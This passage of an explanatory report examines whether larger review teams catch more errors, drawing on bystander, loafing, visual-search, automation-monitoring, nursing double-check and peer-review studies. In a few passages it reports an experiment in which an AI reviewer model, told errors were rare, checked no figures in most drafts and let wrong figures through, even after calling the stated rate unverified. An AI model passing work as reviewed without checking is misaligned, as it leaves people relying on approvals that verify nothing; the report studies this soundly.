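Workers who expected somebody else to volunteer were more likely to do so themselves, the opposite of what a calculating player would do. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that these workers did not want to seem selfish. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told workers that the extra ratings would serve no purpose beyond the payment, and this time volunteering did fall as teams got larger. Staff may therefore volunteer less in larger teams if they think their approval is a formality, but not if they think the review protects the paper. Even someone who volunteers can rate comments, or read a paper, without much care.

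### The break-even point

How far would effort have to fall before extra reviewers were useless? Let p be the detection rate of someone working alone, and r the rate of each member of a team of n. If the members are independent, the team finds more errors than the lone reviewer when

1 − (1 − r)^n > p

Rearranging gives (1 − r)^n < 1 − p. Taking the nth root of both sides, the team comes out ahead only if

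r > 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

If a reviewer finds 70% of errors alone, a team of two such reviewers does no better than one once each person's rate falls to a threshold of 1 − √0.3, or about 45%. At that point, each misses about a third of the errors they would have found alone. The table gives the thresholds for other teams and for a weaker reviewer.

| Reviewers | Each must find more than (p = 0.7) | Share of finds each can lose | Each must find more than (p = 0.3) | Share of finds each can lose |
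|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 35% | 16.3% | 46% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 53% | 11.2% | 63% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 69% | 6.9% | 77% |
| 10 | 11.3% | 84% | 3.5% | 88% |

The seizure experiment lies almost exactly on this line. The rate for a lone witness was 85%, so the thresholds are 61% for two witnesses and 32% for five, and Darley and Latané observed 62% and 31%. With the skinny attacker, the threshold for a pair was 29%, but only 6% helped. In the loafing example above, the rate for each of the two reviewers is 63%, well over the 45% they need.

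If reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the thresholds are too low. Beating a single reviewer is also an easy test, because a team of ten might pass it and still do worse than a team of two.

A volunteer's dilemma in which checks can fail shows how adding reviewers could make each one check less. Suppose that anyone who reads the document has a 70% chance of finding a given error, and that the effort of reading is worth a fifth of the benefit of having it found. One person's reading changes the outcome only if that person finds the error and everyone else misses it, so reading is worth the effort only if the chance that the others miss it is above 0.2/0.7, or 28.6%. With two reviewers, both read, because each has a 30% chance of missing the error, just above that threshold. Together they have a 91% chance of finding it. With n reviewers, where n is more than two, each reads only some of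 the time, and the chance that all of them miss the error is 0.286^(n/(n−1)). The team's chance of finding it falls to 85% with three reviewers, 79% with five and 75% with ten.

Under these assumptions, a team of two finds the most errors. A team of ten finds fewer, but still more than a single reviewer, who finds 70%. The experiments suggest that real people would check more than assumed here, so the actual decline from two reviewers to ten is probably smaller. Still, the argument that large teams do worse than small ones is a better case against large reviews than the claim that a crowd does worse than one person, which would require a collapse in effort that few of these studies found.

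### How a document differs from an emergency

Darley and Latané's participants all heard the seizure and only had to decide whether to report it. A reviewer has to find the error first, so bystander research explains less about reviewers who read "basilar ganglia" without noticing the mistake. Darley and Latané pointed out that reporting the seizure took no skill, since anyone could walk down the hall and find the experimenter. But few people could have recognized "basilar ganglia" as a false anatomical term, however responsible they felt.

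A company also explicitly asks its reviewers to review and gives them a deadline, which should make them feel more responsible than bystanders who happen to hear a stranger's voice on an intercom. Co-authors are somewhere in between, because they have put their names to the paper but perhaps nobody asked them to check any particular part of it.

In an emergency, one helper may be enough, so other witnesses can stop worrying once someone has gone for help. A document can contain any number of errors, so it may need a second reviewer even after the first has done a good job. But reviewers who see that a colleague has already found three mistakes may, like those witnesses, treat the problem as dealt with.

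Careless reviewers also lack the guilt that may push some bystanders to act after a minute or two. The students who failed to report the seizure knew that a man might be dying, and they were visibly distressed. A reviewer who skims page 30 and misses a mistake feels no distress, because as far as they know, there was nothing to find.

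## The case that reviewers miss the same errors

People who think headcount matters little argue that reviewers can all work hard and still miss the same errors. Reviewers of the same paper often share training, instructions and deadlines, and they trust the same authors. If any of these leads one reviewer to overlook an error, it will probably lead the others to overlook it too.

### A ceiling on what a group can find

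The simplest version of this position changes one thing in the pooled-detection formula. Suppose a share s of the errors is invisible to everyone on the team, and each reviewer independently finds any other error with probability p. Pooled detection with n reviewers is then

(1 − s)(1 − (1 − p)^n)

Adding reviewers brings the second factor closer to 1 but leaves the first unchanged, so the team can never find more than 1 − s of the errors. If s = 0.3 and p = 0.5, one reviewer finds 35% of the errors, three find 61%, and ten find just under the limit of 70%.

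The table shows three kinds of document in which a single reviewer would find 35% of the errors. A manager who had tested only one reviewer might expect ten to find nearly all of them.

| Reviewers | All errors equally hard | 30% invisible, the rest found half the time | Half found 60% of the time, half found 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 61.3% | 60.4% |
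| 5 | 88.4% | 67.8% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 69.9% | 82.6% |

Whether an error is invisible depends on who is reviewing. Bryan Moore, the outside neurologist, noticed the "basilar ganglia", so that error was invisible at most to the people who had read the paper before him. Another neurologist on the team might have raised the limit on how many errors it could catch, while another ten engineers probably would not have. Adding reviewers therefore stops helping only when the new ones resemble the old ones.

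### Errors of unequal difficulty

In the last column of the table, no error is invisible and the reviewers never influence each other, yet they still find far fewer errors than the original formula would give. An error that one reviewer has missed is probably one of the hard ones, so a second reviewer will miss it about 75% of the time, compared with 65% for an error picked at random.

Let m be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular error. Two reviewers both miss it with probability m². Across all the errors in the document, the average of m² equals the square of the average m plus the variance of m, which measures how much m differs from error to error. The original formula leaves out the variance. Here the average m is 0.65, whose square is 0.4225, and the variance is 0.0625. Together, two reviewers therefore miss 48.5% of the errors and find 51.5%.

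The last two columns differ by less than a percentage point with three reviewers and by almost 13 points with ten, so an experiment on small groups can't easily distinguish hard errors from invisible ones. In Panko's spreadsheet experiment, individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. These results fit the ceiling model if 16% of the errors were invisible and each student had a 75% chance of finding each of the others. A fourth student would then have added almost nothing. But many models with two unknowns would fit two results, and the hardest errors may just have needed more readers.

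Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, found a way to separate chance misses from repeatable ones. They asked people to look for a letter T among Ls and showed each display twice, mixed in with hundreds of others. Suppose someone misses 20% of the targets each time. If chance alone is responsible, that person will miss 4% of them both times. If the same targets always escape notice, the figure will be 20%. A result in between, such as 10%, implies that about 8.6% of the targets are beyond that person:

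(0.10 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.086

When the letters were white on plain gray, nearly all misses were due to chance. When they varied in brightness and lay on a noisy background resembling a mammogram, people missed some targets by chance and others repeatedly, and repeated misses were more common for faint letters. Li and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, so a target that one person missed twice might have been obvious to someone else. But a faint letter is probably hard for most people to see. By analogy, extra readers should catch plain typos more reliably than errors that look almost right.

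### Pages and data that nobody checks

Large teams usually divide the reading. Suppose forty authors review a paper with ten sections, and each reads only the section closest to their own work. About four people then have a chance to catch an error within any one section. But if a table in section 3 contradicts a sentence in section 8, nobody will notice, however carefully they read or however many authors are added, because nobody reads both sections.

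Reviewers can also read every page without looking at the data behind it. A score copied from the wrong row reads just as well as the right one. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI model reviewed short briefs on company finances, some of which contained one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period or one with transposed digits. The model could look up lines in the companies' official filings. Across the three versions of one experiment, it corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. In all 16 cases where it left a wrong figure in place, it had not looked up such a line.

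The reviewer caught 89% of the errors that gave one company a figure belonging to another in the same brief, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. These errors left a duplicate number in the text, so they were the only kind a reader could suspect without opening the filings. Lijo tested a single AI model, so the percentages may not apply to people, but people who review only the finished text lack the same evidence.

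### Trust in a source that is usually right

Reviewers have little reason to stop at a fluent sentence from a reliable source. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people read medical images alongside an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even if three such readers were otherwise independent, the chance that at least one rated the image correctly would be only 48%. Because they all see the same suggestion, it can mislead them in the same direction even if they never talk to each other.

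*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, however, found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. So a reviewer can be skeptical of AI in general and still read its most confident sentences least carefully.

Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer model trusts the writer too much. The drafts contained an error 30% of the time. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, it checked at least one figure in all 40 drafts, and none of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When he gave the rate as 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure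 unverified and still checked nothing.

Reliable AI may also make reviewers worse at recognizing its failures. *The Institutional Window* presents a model in which people build skill by working through cases where the AI fails, and lose it when they defer to the AI. The more reliable the AI, the fewer failures they learn from, and the more cases they must work through themselves to stay competent. In the model, radiologists must work through more than nine cases in ten. If a whole department relies on the same system, its members could lose the same skills together.

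### Rare errors

Vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether people miss things because they are rare. In their simulated baggage check, reducing the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets people missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

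Wolfe and colleagues then had two people search the same images. The pair missed as many targets as the better searcher did alone, because when one missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Making people search for longer didn't help either. It worked better to insert bursts of 40 images, half of them containing a target, and tell people how they had done. They then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms.

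This increase in false alarms suggests that the searchers had become more willing to report a target but no better at seeing one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and reached a similar conclusion. Rarity made people demand much more evidence before reporting a target, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but did not reliably change their ability to distinguish targets from the background. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. If every reviewer of a usually clean paper demands more evidence in this way, they may all leave a faint sign of an error unreported.

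Wolfe's result for pairs does not hold for every task. Cymek's pairs searched for a hidden letter, and their misses overlapped only slightly more than independent misses would. In *It's not a tumor*, Corbett and Munneke had students look at mammograms for half a second and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they thought a tumor was present. Averaging the ratings of two people who had worked separately improved detection, even after allowing for false alarms. If one person rates an image 40 and another rates it 80, a yes-or-no vote is tied, but the average of 60 counts as a yes. Pairs can therefore do better if they share weak suspicions as well as firm findings. Corbett and Munneke also used people's results on one task to choose pairs whose errors overlapped least, and these pairs did well on a different task.

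A type of error can also be rare in a document that has many other mistakes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers of medical papers probably expect typos and wrong decimals, but few will have seen an invented body part.

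The laboratory results may exaggerate how much rarity affects document reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and reviewers almost never get such feedback. Smaller studies also reported more extreme effects, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results. Planted-error experiments have the opposite weakness, because they put many errors into a few pages and may encourage people to search harder than usual.

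### When checking does not pay

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out that it would be unreasonable to spend much energy looking for lions in Minneapolis. Reviewers who expect few errors may reason the same way. Suppose a share q of documents contain an error, and a check that takes k minutes per document catches every error and saves L minutes each time it does. The check saves qL minutes per document on average, so it saves more time than it takes only if q is greater than k/L.

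Lijo told his AI reviewer how long checking took and how much time an error would lose. Each brief had nine figures, and looking one up took 3 minutes, so a full check took 27. A wrong figure that reached the client counted as 600 minutes lost. A full check therefore saved time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. The reviewer followed this arithmetic fairly closely. When told that 2% of drafts were wrong, it checked no figures in three-quarters of the drafts it reviewed, and when told 10% or more, it checked every figure.

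A second reviewer is much harder to justify than the first. Suppose each reviewer takes 27 minutes and independently catches 70% of errors. The first is worth having if more than 6.4% of documents contain an error. The second catches only 70% of the errors the first missed, or 21% of all errors, so it is worth adding only if more than 21% of documents contain an error. For a third reviewer, the threshold is 71%. If reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the thresholds for the second and third are even higher.

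These thresholds depend heavily on the loss. If an error in a launch presentation loses the company 100 hours instead of ten, a full check is worthwhile at error rates above 0.45%. A partial check can be worthwhile when a full one isn't. With a single lookup, Lijo's reviewer caught about a third of the wrong figures, which would make the lookup worthwhile above roughly 1.6% if an error loses ten hours. But in the experiment with truthful error rates, 96% of its reviews checked either all nine figures or none.

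Lijo also models a reviewer who can stop at any point. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, however long the search has already lasted. Finding it saves c − R minutes, where c is the loss if it gets through and R is the time needed to repair it. One more minute of searching is worth it as long as the chance that an undiscovered error remains is above

κ/(c − R)

With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the reviewer should stop when the chance that an error remains falls to about 0.85%. This takes about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts start with an error, and about 4 if 2% do. In both cases, 0.85% of final documents contain an error. Better drafts make review faster but leave just as many errors in the result, until the drafts are so good that checking isn't worthwhile.

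#### Paying people to watch reliable AI

Even if an employer wants every output checked, it still has to persuade people to do it. Suppose a worker earns a bonus B for each correct output and can either check the AI's work, at a personal cost of k, or submit it unread. Checking catches every error and earns B − k. Submitting it unread earns B(1 − q) on average, where q is now the AI's error rate. The worker will check only if

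B ≥ k/q

If checking an output takes a dollar's worth of effort, the bonus has to be $10 per output when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $100 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Almost all of the money rewards outputs that would have been correct anyway.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they conclude that a rational company may delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures without human oversight, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that when pay depends only on whether the submitted work is correct, the amount needed to sustain effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. This applies to random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy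 and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers.

They propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, a $20 bonus is worth an average of $1 per output to someone who checks everything. That covers the dollar's worth of effort that checking takes, however reliable the AI is, as long as workers can't tell which errors are planted. Chen and Howe tested a related idea without the bonus, by adding many images that always contained a target. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, so Chen and Howe did not recommend trying the method in clinics.

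Most reviewers of a showcase paper get a salary and no bonus for accuracy, so the model doesn't describe them exactly. They may still care about their reputation or want the paper to be right. But if 99 papers out of 100 are fine, a reviewer who approves everything unread will have nearly the same record as one who checks every number.

### The same misses from people who work alone

Diffusion of responsibility predicts that reviewers will find more errors when told that nobody else is checking. If shared blind spots are the cause, they will still miss the same errors. Researchers can test this by having people review a document alone, without expecting a partner, and comparing what they missed.

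Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet study comes close to this test. The hypothetical groups of three corrected 81% of the errors, but would have corrected 93% if the students' misses had been independent. Diffusion of responsibility can't explain the gap, because the students worked alone. Some errors were harder than others for most of the students, perhaps because they had taken similar courses.

The two effects can also occur together. A reviewer may read less carefully because forty others are reading, and the errors that person misses may be hard ones that the others would have missed anyway. In that case the reduced effort does little harm. It does more harm when the reviewer who relaxes is the only one who could have recognized the error, such as the one neurologist on a team of engineers.

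## Do people check less when someone else is also checking?

In experiments, people who were told that a partner was checking the same thing checked less than people working alone in some settings but not in others. Even when their members checked less, pairs often found more errors than one person. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin ran many of these experiments.

### Two people watching one chemical plant

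Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, which took mental arithmetic, and changed coolant by opening valves in the right order. They also monitored an automatic system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. The researchers told them the system was reliable but not perfect. Participants could check a diagnosis by clicking on two readings, but only if they started within five seconds.

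Some participants did all three jobs alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only their combined score would count. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. The gap widened over the 48 minutes because people working alone gradually checked slightly more and people with a partner slightly less. Pairs covered 125 diagnoses between them, counting any that either partner checked. That was 13 more than people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

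The automatic system never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured effort but not errors found. Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures for people to find. Participants who expected the researchers to evaluate them only as a pair made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person.

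#### Why a 25% drop should not have been enough

Suppose someone working alone finds 70% of failures. A 25% drop takes that person to 52.5%, and two such people with independent misses would together find

1 − (1 − 0.525)^2 = 77%

The break-even formula implies that each reviewer would have to lose 35% before the pair did no better than one person alone, so something besides the drop in effort must explain the tie.

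The people working alone may have been too good to beat. If one person finds a share p of the failures and each partner finds 0.75p, the pair does better only when

1 − (1 − 0.75p)^2 > p

The left side equals 1.5p − 0.5625p². Subtracting p from both sides and dividing by p leaves 0.5 > 0.5625p, so p must be below about 89%. At 95%, for example, each partner would find 71% and the pair 92%, slightly less than one person alone. A solo rate that high is plausible for a task that needs diligence more than skill. Cymek and colleagues note that one motivated person can usually check an automated system completely. They add that people working alone did so well in earlier experiments of this kind that it was hard to tell whether a pair could do better.

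The partners' checks may also have overlapped. If two people each find 52.5% of the failures but only 70% together, they both miss the same 30%, compared with 22.6% if their misses were independent. That could happen if the valves and the arithmetic distracted both partners at the same moments. But there was no sign of this in the 2016 experiment, where partners each checked 59% of the diagnoses. At that rate, a pair checking independently would cover about 119 diagnoses, and the actual pairs covered 125.

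Small samples are another possible reason. If half of the 36 participants in 2016 worked in pairs, there were nine pairs, and a comparison with so few can easily miss a real difference. The number of diagnoses that nobody checked fell 40%, from 32 to 19, which would matter to a plant manager even if the drop was not statistically significant.

#### Expecting individual feedback

The 2018 follow-up also included pairs whose members expected to learn afterwards how each had done. They checked about as much as people working alone, and each pair found more failures than one person did. An earlier experiment with 46 people, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), had similar results. People with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures, but the effect shrank when the researchers said they would track and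 report each person's monitoring.

Both results fit the finding that people loaf less when somebody can identify their contribution. Expecting someone to look at their individual results was enough to make participants work harder. They did so even before they had received any feedback, so they were not learning from their mistakes.

### Blinded and open inspection

People who monitored the chemical plant also had to attend to two other tasks, but participants in Cymek's mammogram experiments only had to search for the letter E. The images were blurred at first, and participants sharpened one patch at a time by moving the mouse over it, so Cymek could record how much of each image they examined and for how long. A colored frame signaled when they were taking too long.

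Inspectors in the blinded experiment showed no sign of loafing. The first and second inspectors each examined 87% to 89% of the image area, the same as people working alone, and their search times were not significantly different from the solo inspectors' times. They also reported working as hard as they would have on their own. This is why the pairs described earlier got almost the full benefit the pooled-detection formula predicts.

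The open experiment had 57 participants. Second inspectors saw marks on the images and believed their partner had made them, but Cymek had scripted the marks. In the first three quarters of the images, every target had a mark, so the partner appeared perfect. In the last quarter, no target had a mark, so the second inspectors had nine targets to find themselves.

| Inspector | Seconds per image | Share of image examined | Targets found in last quarter (of 9) | False alarms |
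|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 89% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First of two | 8.9 | 91% | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second of two | 7.0 | 87% | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 98% | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors. They spent only 8% less than people working alone, which could be chance, so this isn't clear evidence of loafing in the usual sense. Much of the gap came from the first inspectors, who searched longer than people working alone, perhaps because they knew someone would see their marks. That difference also narrowly missed statistical significance.

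The second inspectors seem to have known that they were doing less. They averaged 5.2 on a seven-point scale when asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, while first inspectors averaged 6.1. Participants in the seizure experiment, by contrast, denied that other people had affected them. If reviewers know they are easing off, a company may learn something by asking them, at least if they can answer anonymously.

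Second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms than anyone else. In a document review, this would save time on mistaken objections, but the same reluctance to object could stop a reviewer from reporting a real error that the first reviewer missed.

In the last quarter of the images, pairs found 67% of the targets in the open experiment and 70% in the blinded one. Cymek concludes that neither arrangement was clearly better. But Cymek created the open pairs artificially, by combining the results of real first inspectors with those of second inspectors who had seen the scripted marks earlier but saw none in that quarter. In a genuine open review, the second inspector would have seen marks on fewer than half of the targets. Some people might then have stopped looking once they had confirmed the marks, while others might have searched harder after noticing how much their partner had missed.

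Evidence from other tasks slightly favors keeping checkers apart. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues had 198 people work in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route (*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, 2025). Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Everyone was better at matching one piece of information against another than at analyzing and combining several. In Dutch breast screening, according to Cymek, blinded double reading found marginally more cancers than open double reading, with slightly more false alarms.

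### Following a reliable colleague

Second checkers reduce their effort most when they have reason to think the first checker has already found everything. Cymek describes a 1997 laboratory experiment in which people checked a document for errors after someone else had checked it. When the first person was highly reliable, the second spent less time on the document and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first person was less reliable. The task is closer to reviewing a paper than monitoring a chemical plant or searching for a letter.

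A colleague's reputation may affect a second checker less than seeing the colleague's work does. In another experiment that Cymek reviews, people searched ultrasound images of a copper component for cracks and other flaws after a first inspector had checked them. Researchers told some of these people that the first inspector was highly experienced. Everyone could see that the inspector had found only 66% of the flaws, and the people told about the inspector's experience found as many of the remaining flaws as the others did. By contrast, reviewers of a showcase paper often know their colleagues' reputations but seldom find out what those colleagues missed.

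In two 2022 experiments, Cymek and Manzey had participants check the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. In the blinded version, paired participants worked as hard as people on their own. In the open version, second inspectors who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked much less and missed more defects. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both versions. Cymek suspects that the extra workload explains why second inspectors cut back so much more here than in the mammogram task. Most people who review a colleague's paper also have their own work to do, so they may behave more like the people checking chemicals.

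#### A robot as the first inspector

In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the human partner with an industrial robot arm called Panda. They asked 42 students to search images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which the robot had apparently marked the defects. The robot could not inspect anything, and the researchers had chosen in advance which defects it would mark. It marked every defect in the first 240 images and missed five in the last 80.

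People working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.30. None of the measures of effort explained the difference. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. In the questionnaire afterwards, both said they had worked hard, felt responsible for the task and done it well.

Cymek and colleagues think the participants with the robot were looking without seeing. In earlier research on automated assistants, people opened information that exposed an error, missed the error, and afterwards could not recall the information. A company that records how long reviewers keep a document open, or which pages they scroll through, therefore might not be able to tell attentive reviewers from inattentive ones using those records.

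The result is suggestive but not strong. It depends on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The extreme rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result, without any effect of teamwork. The participants with the robot had gone through 240 images without finding a single defect that it had missed, while the people working alone had been finding defects all along. The experiments on baggage checks showed that rarity alone makes people miss more. Separating the two explanations would take a third group, working alone on boards that hardly ever had a defect.

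Even with this loss, the robot helped overall. The last 80 images contained 24 defects, and the robot marked 19 of them. If participants left those marks in place and added 3.3 of their own, the human and the robot together found 93% of the defects, compared with about 80% for people working alone. The drop in attention affected only the defects that the robot missed, which were the ones the second inspector was there to catch.

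Laboratory experiments may understate the problem, because participants know they are in a study. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the researchers suggest that motivation drops much more during long, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek told Robohub that the next step was to test skilled workers in real workplaces.

### Double checks and second signatures in hospitals

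The way nurses double-check medicines often differs from hospital policy. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine. The policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses double-checked 94% of them, but did so independently for only 36 doses, or 1%. In the other double checks, one nurse told the other something about what they should find.

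When nurses completed a required double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses, compared with 71 when they skipped the check or did not finish it. Many of these errors were minor, because the count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. A second nurse who already knew what to expect made no measurable difference. Nurses checked only 36 doses independently, which is too few to show whether an independent check would have helped.

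For other medicines, double-checking was optional. There were 29 errors per 100 doses when nurses chose to double-check and 37 when they did not. Nurses may check more carefully when they have decided for themselves that a dose needs it. They may also have double-checked when they had more time, so the check itself might not explain the difference.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double checks and what gets them to comply. Interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medication rooms made double checks harder to do, and sometimes no second nurse was available. Nurses also skipped checks they thought unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues warn that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the second nurse verified anything independently. Similarly, a list of approvals on a company's paper doesn't show that the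 approvers verified anything independently.

Studies that compare double-checking with single-checking on real wards are therefore hard to interpret. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, the systematic review that ISMP disputed, covered 13 studies and found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. According to Zhao and colleagues, only three of the 13 were of good quality. One of those found a significant benefit, another did not, and the third reported only how often nurses complied.

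*Evaluating independent double checks* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) describes a pediatric intensive care unit that stopped requiring independent double checks for most medicines. Neither errors nor harm to patients differed between the two periods. This is some evidence against double-checking, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison in one unit. If the checks had been as rarely independent as those in Sydney, the unit lost very little by dropping them.

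#### Simulations with planted errors

Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can watch the checks and know how many errors there are. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses on a simulated patient. According to ISMP, 9% of the single-check group noticed a wrong dose, compared with 33% of the double-check group. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%.

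Both increases are larger than the pooled-detection formula predicts for two independent checkers, which is a rise from 9% to 17% and from 54% to 79%. Working together probably does not explain the excess. The single-check group handled midazolam and the other group handled insulin, and nurses may take more care with insulin anyway. The 33% is also only seven of 21 pairs. In some pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured or hurried them. The formula does not allow for a second checker undoing the first one's detection.

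The best test so far of independent checks is *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomized simulation trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 sessions, two nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes double-checking independently. The last column of the table applies the pooled-detection formula to the solo rates.

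| Nurses | Errors found by single check | Errors found by double check | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, adding a second nurse produced about half of the predicted gain. Experienced nurses got most of it, and the share of errors they missed fell by more than half. Less experienced nurses got none, and found slightly fewer errors with a double check, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

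The researchers measured loafing by comparing how nurses did alone with how they did as the first of two checkers. They report in Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that nurses were 10% less likely to find a planted error when working in pairs. A drop of that size would lower the formula's prediction for all nurses from 89% to 84%, which is still well above the 78% the nurses achieved.

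Loafing was more serious among the less experienced nurses. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first checker, which implies that first checkers found about 58% of the errors. Two independent nurses at that rate would find 82%, but the double checks found 67%, so the second nurse caught only about a fifth of the errors that the first had missed. These estimates are rough, because the published rates come from statistical models that adjust for other factors. But loafing by the first checker accounts for less than half of the gap between the double checks and what two nurses would find if each checked as well as they did alone. The second checkers may have loafed even more, or the two nurses may have missed the same errors.

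Zhao and colleagues mention that junior nurses can also hesitate to question how a senior nurse has prepared a medicine. An error that a nurse noticed but didn't mention would look the same in the results as one the nurse missed.

The researchers who ran the trial conclude that independent double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal safety measure, partly because it added about five minutes to each set of medicines. They would rather help nurses get better at checking alone. Their results also support a narrower policy, in which experienced nurses double-check only the most dangerous drugs, because halving the number of missed errors is worth five extra minutes when one of those errors could kill a child.

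### From two checkers to forty

Nearly all of these experiments compare one checker with two. Apart from the nurses, most participants were students or other volunteers, who spent an hour or two looking for errors that researchers had defined for them in advance. They also knew there were errors to find. Someone reviewing a showcase paper may not know what kind of error to look for, and may have to compare a chart with a table thirty pages away.

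Many of the pairs in the Berlin experiments were also fake. Cymek's inspectors logged in together and saw a connection icon flash on the screen, but their computers were not connected. This was a good way to test how merely believing you have a partner affects effort, but it could not show what happens when two people discuss a doubtful case or when one talks the other out of an objection.

For anyone running a big review, the largest gap in the evidence is the effect of group size. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security. In his model, each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. The table illustrates this with checkers who each find 70% of errors alone and lose 15 percentage points for every person added. In the last column, they lose 15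 points when the first partner joins and nothing after that.

| Checkers | Each finds, if the loss grows | Team finds, if the loss grows | Team finds, if the loss happens once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 78% | 91% |
| 4 | 25% | 68% | 96% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 98% |

An experiment that compares one checker with two can't show whether people keep checking less as the team grows beyond two. Online workers volunteered just as often in teams of 300 as in teams of three, which is a reason to doubt that the decline continues. But those workers were deciding whether to take on a job, and nobody measured how carefully they did it.

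## How many planted errors do peer reviewers find?

Reviewing a journal manuscript is much closer to checking a showcase paper than searching images for cracks is. Peer reviewers read a whole manuscript in or near their own field, and nobody tells them what kinds of error it may contain. Researchers at medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts and sent the manuscripts to hundreds of reviewers to measure how many errors they find. In three such experiments, the average reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the errors the researchers counted.

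### Three experiments at medical journals

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper about a fictitious clinical trial and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to 262 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal, and the 203 who replied missed two-thirds of the major errors on average. About two-thirds of them also did not notice that the results did not support the paper's conclusions.

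The same year, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish and added eight errors. Of the 420 reviewers who received it, 221 sent back a report. They found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

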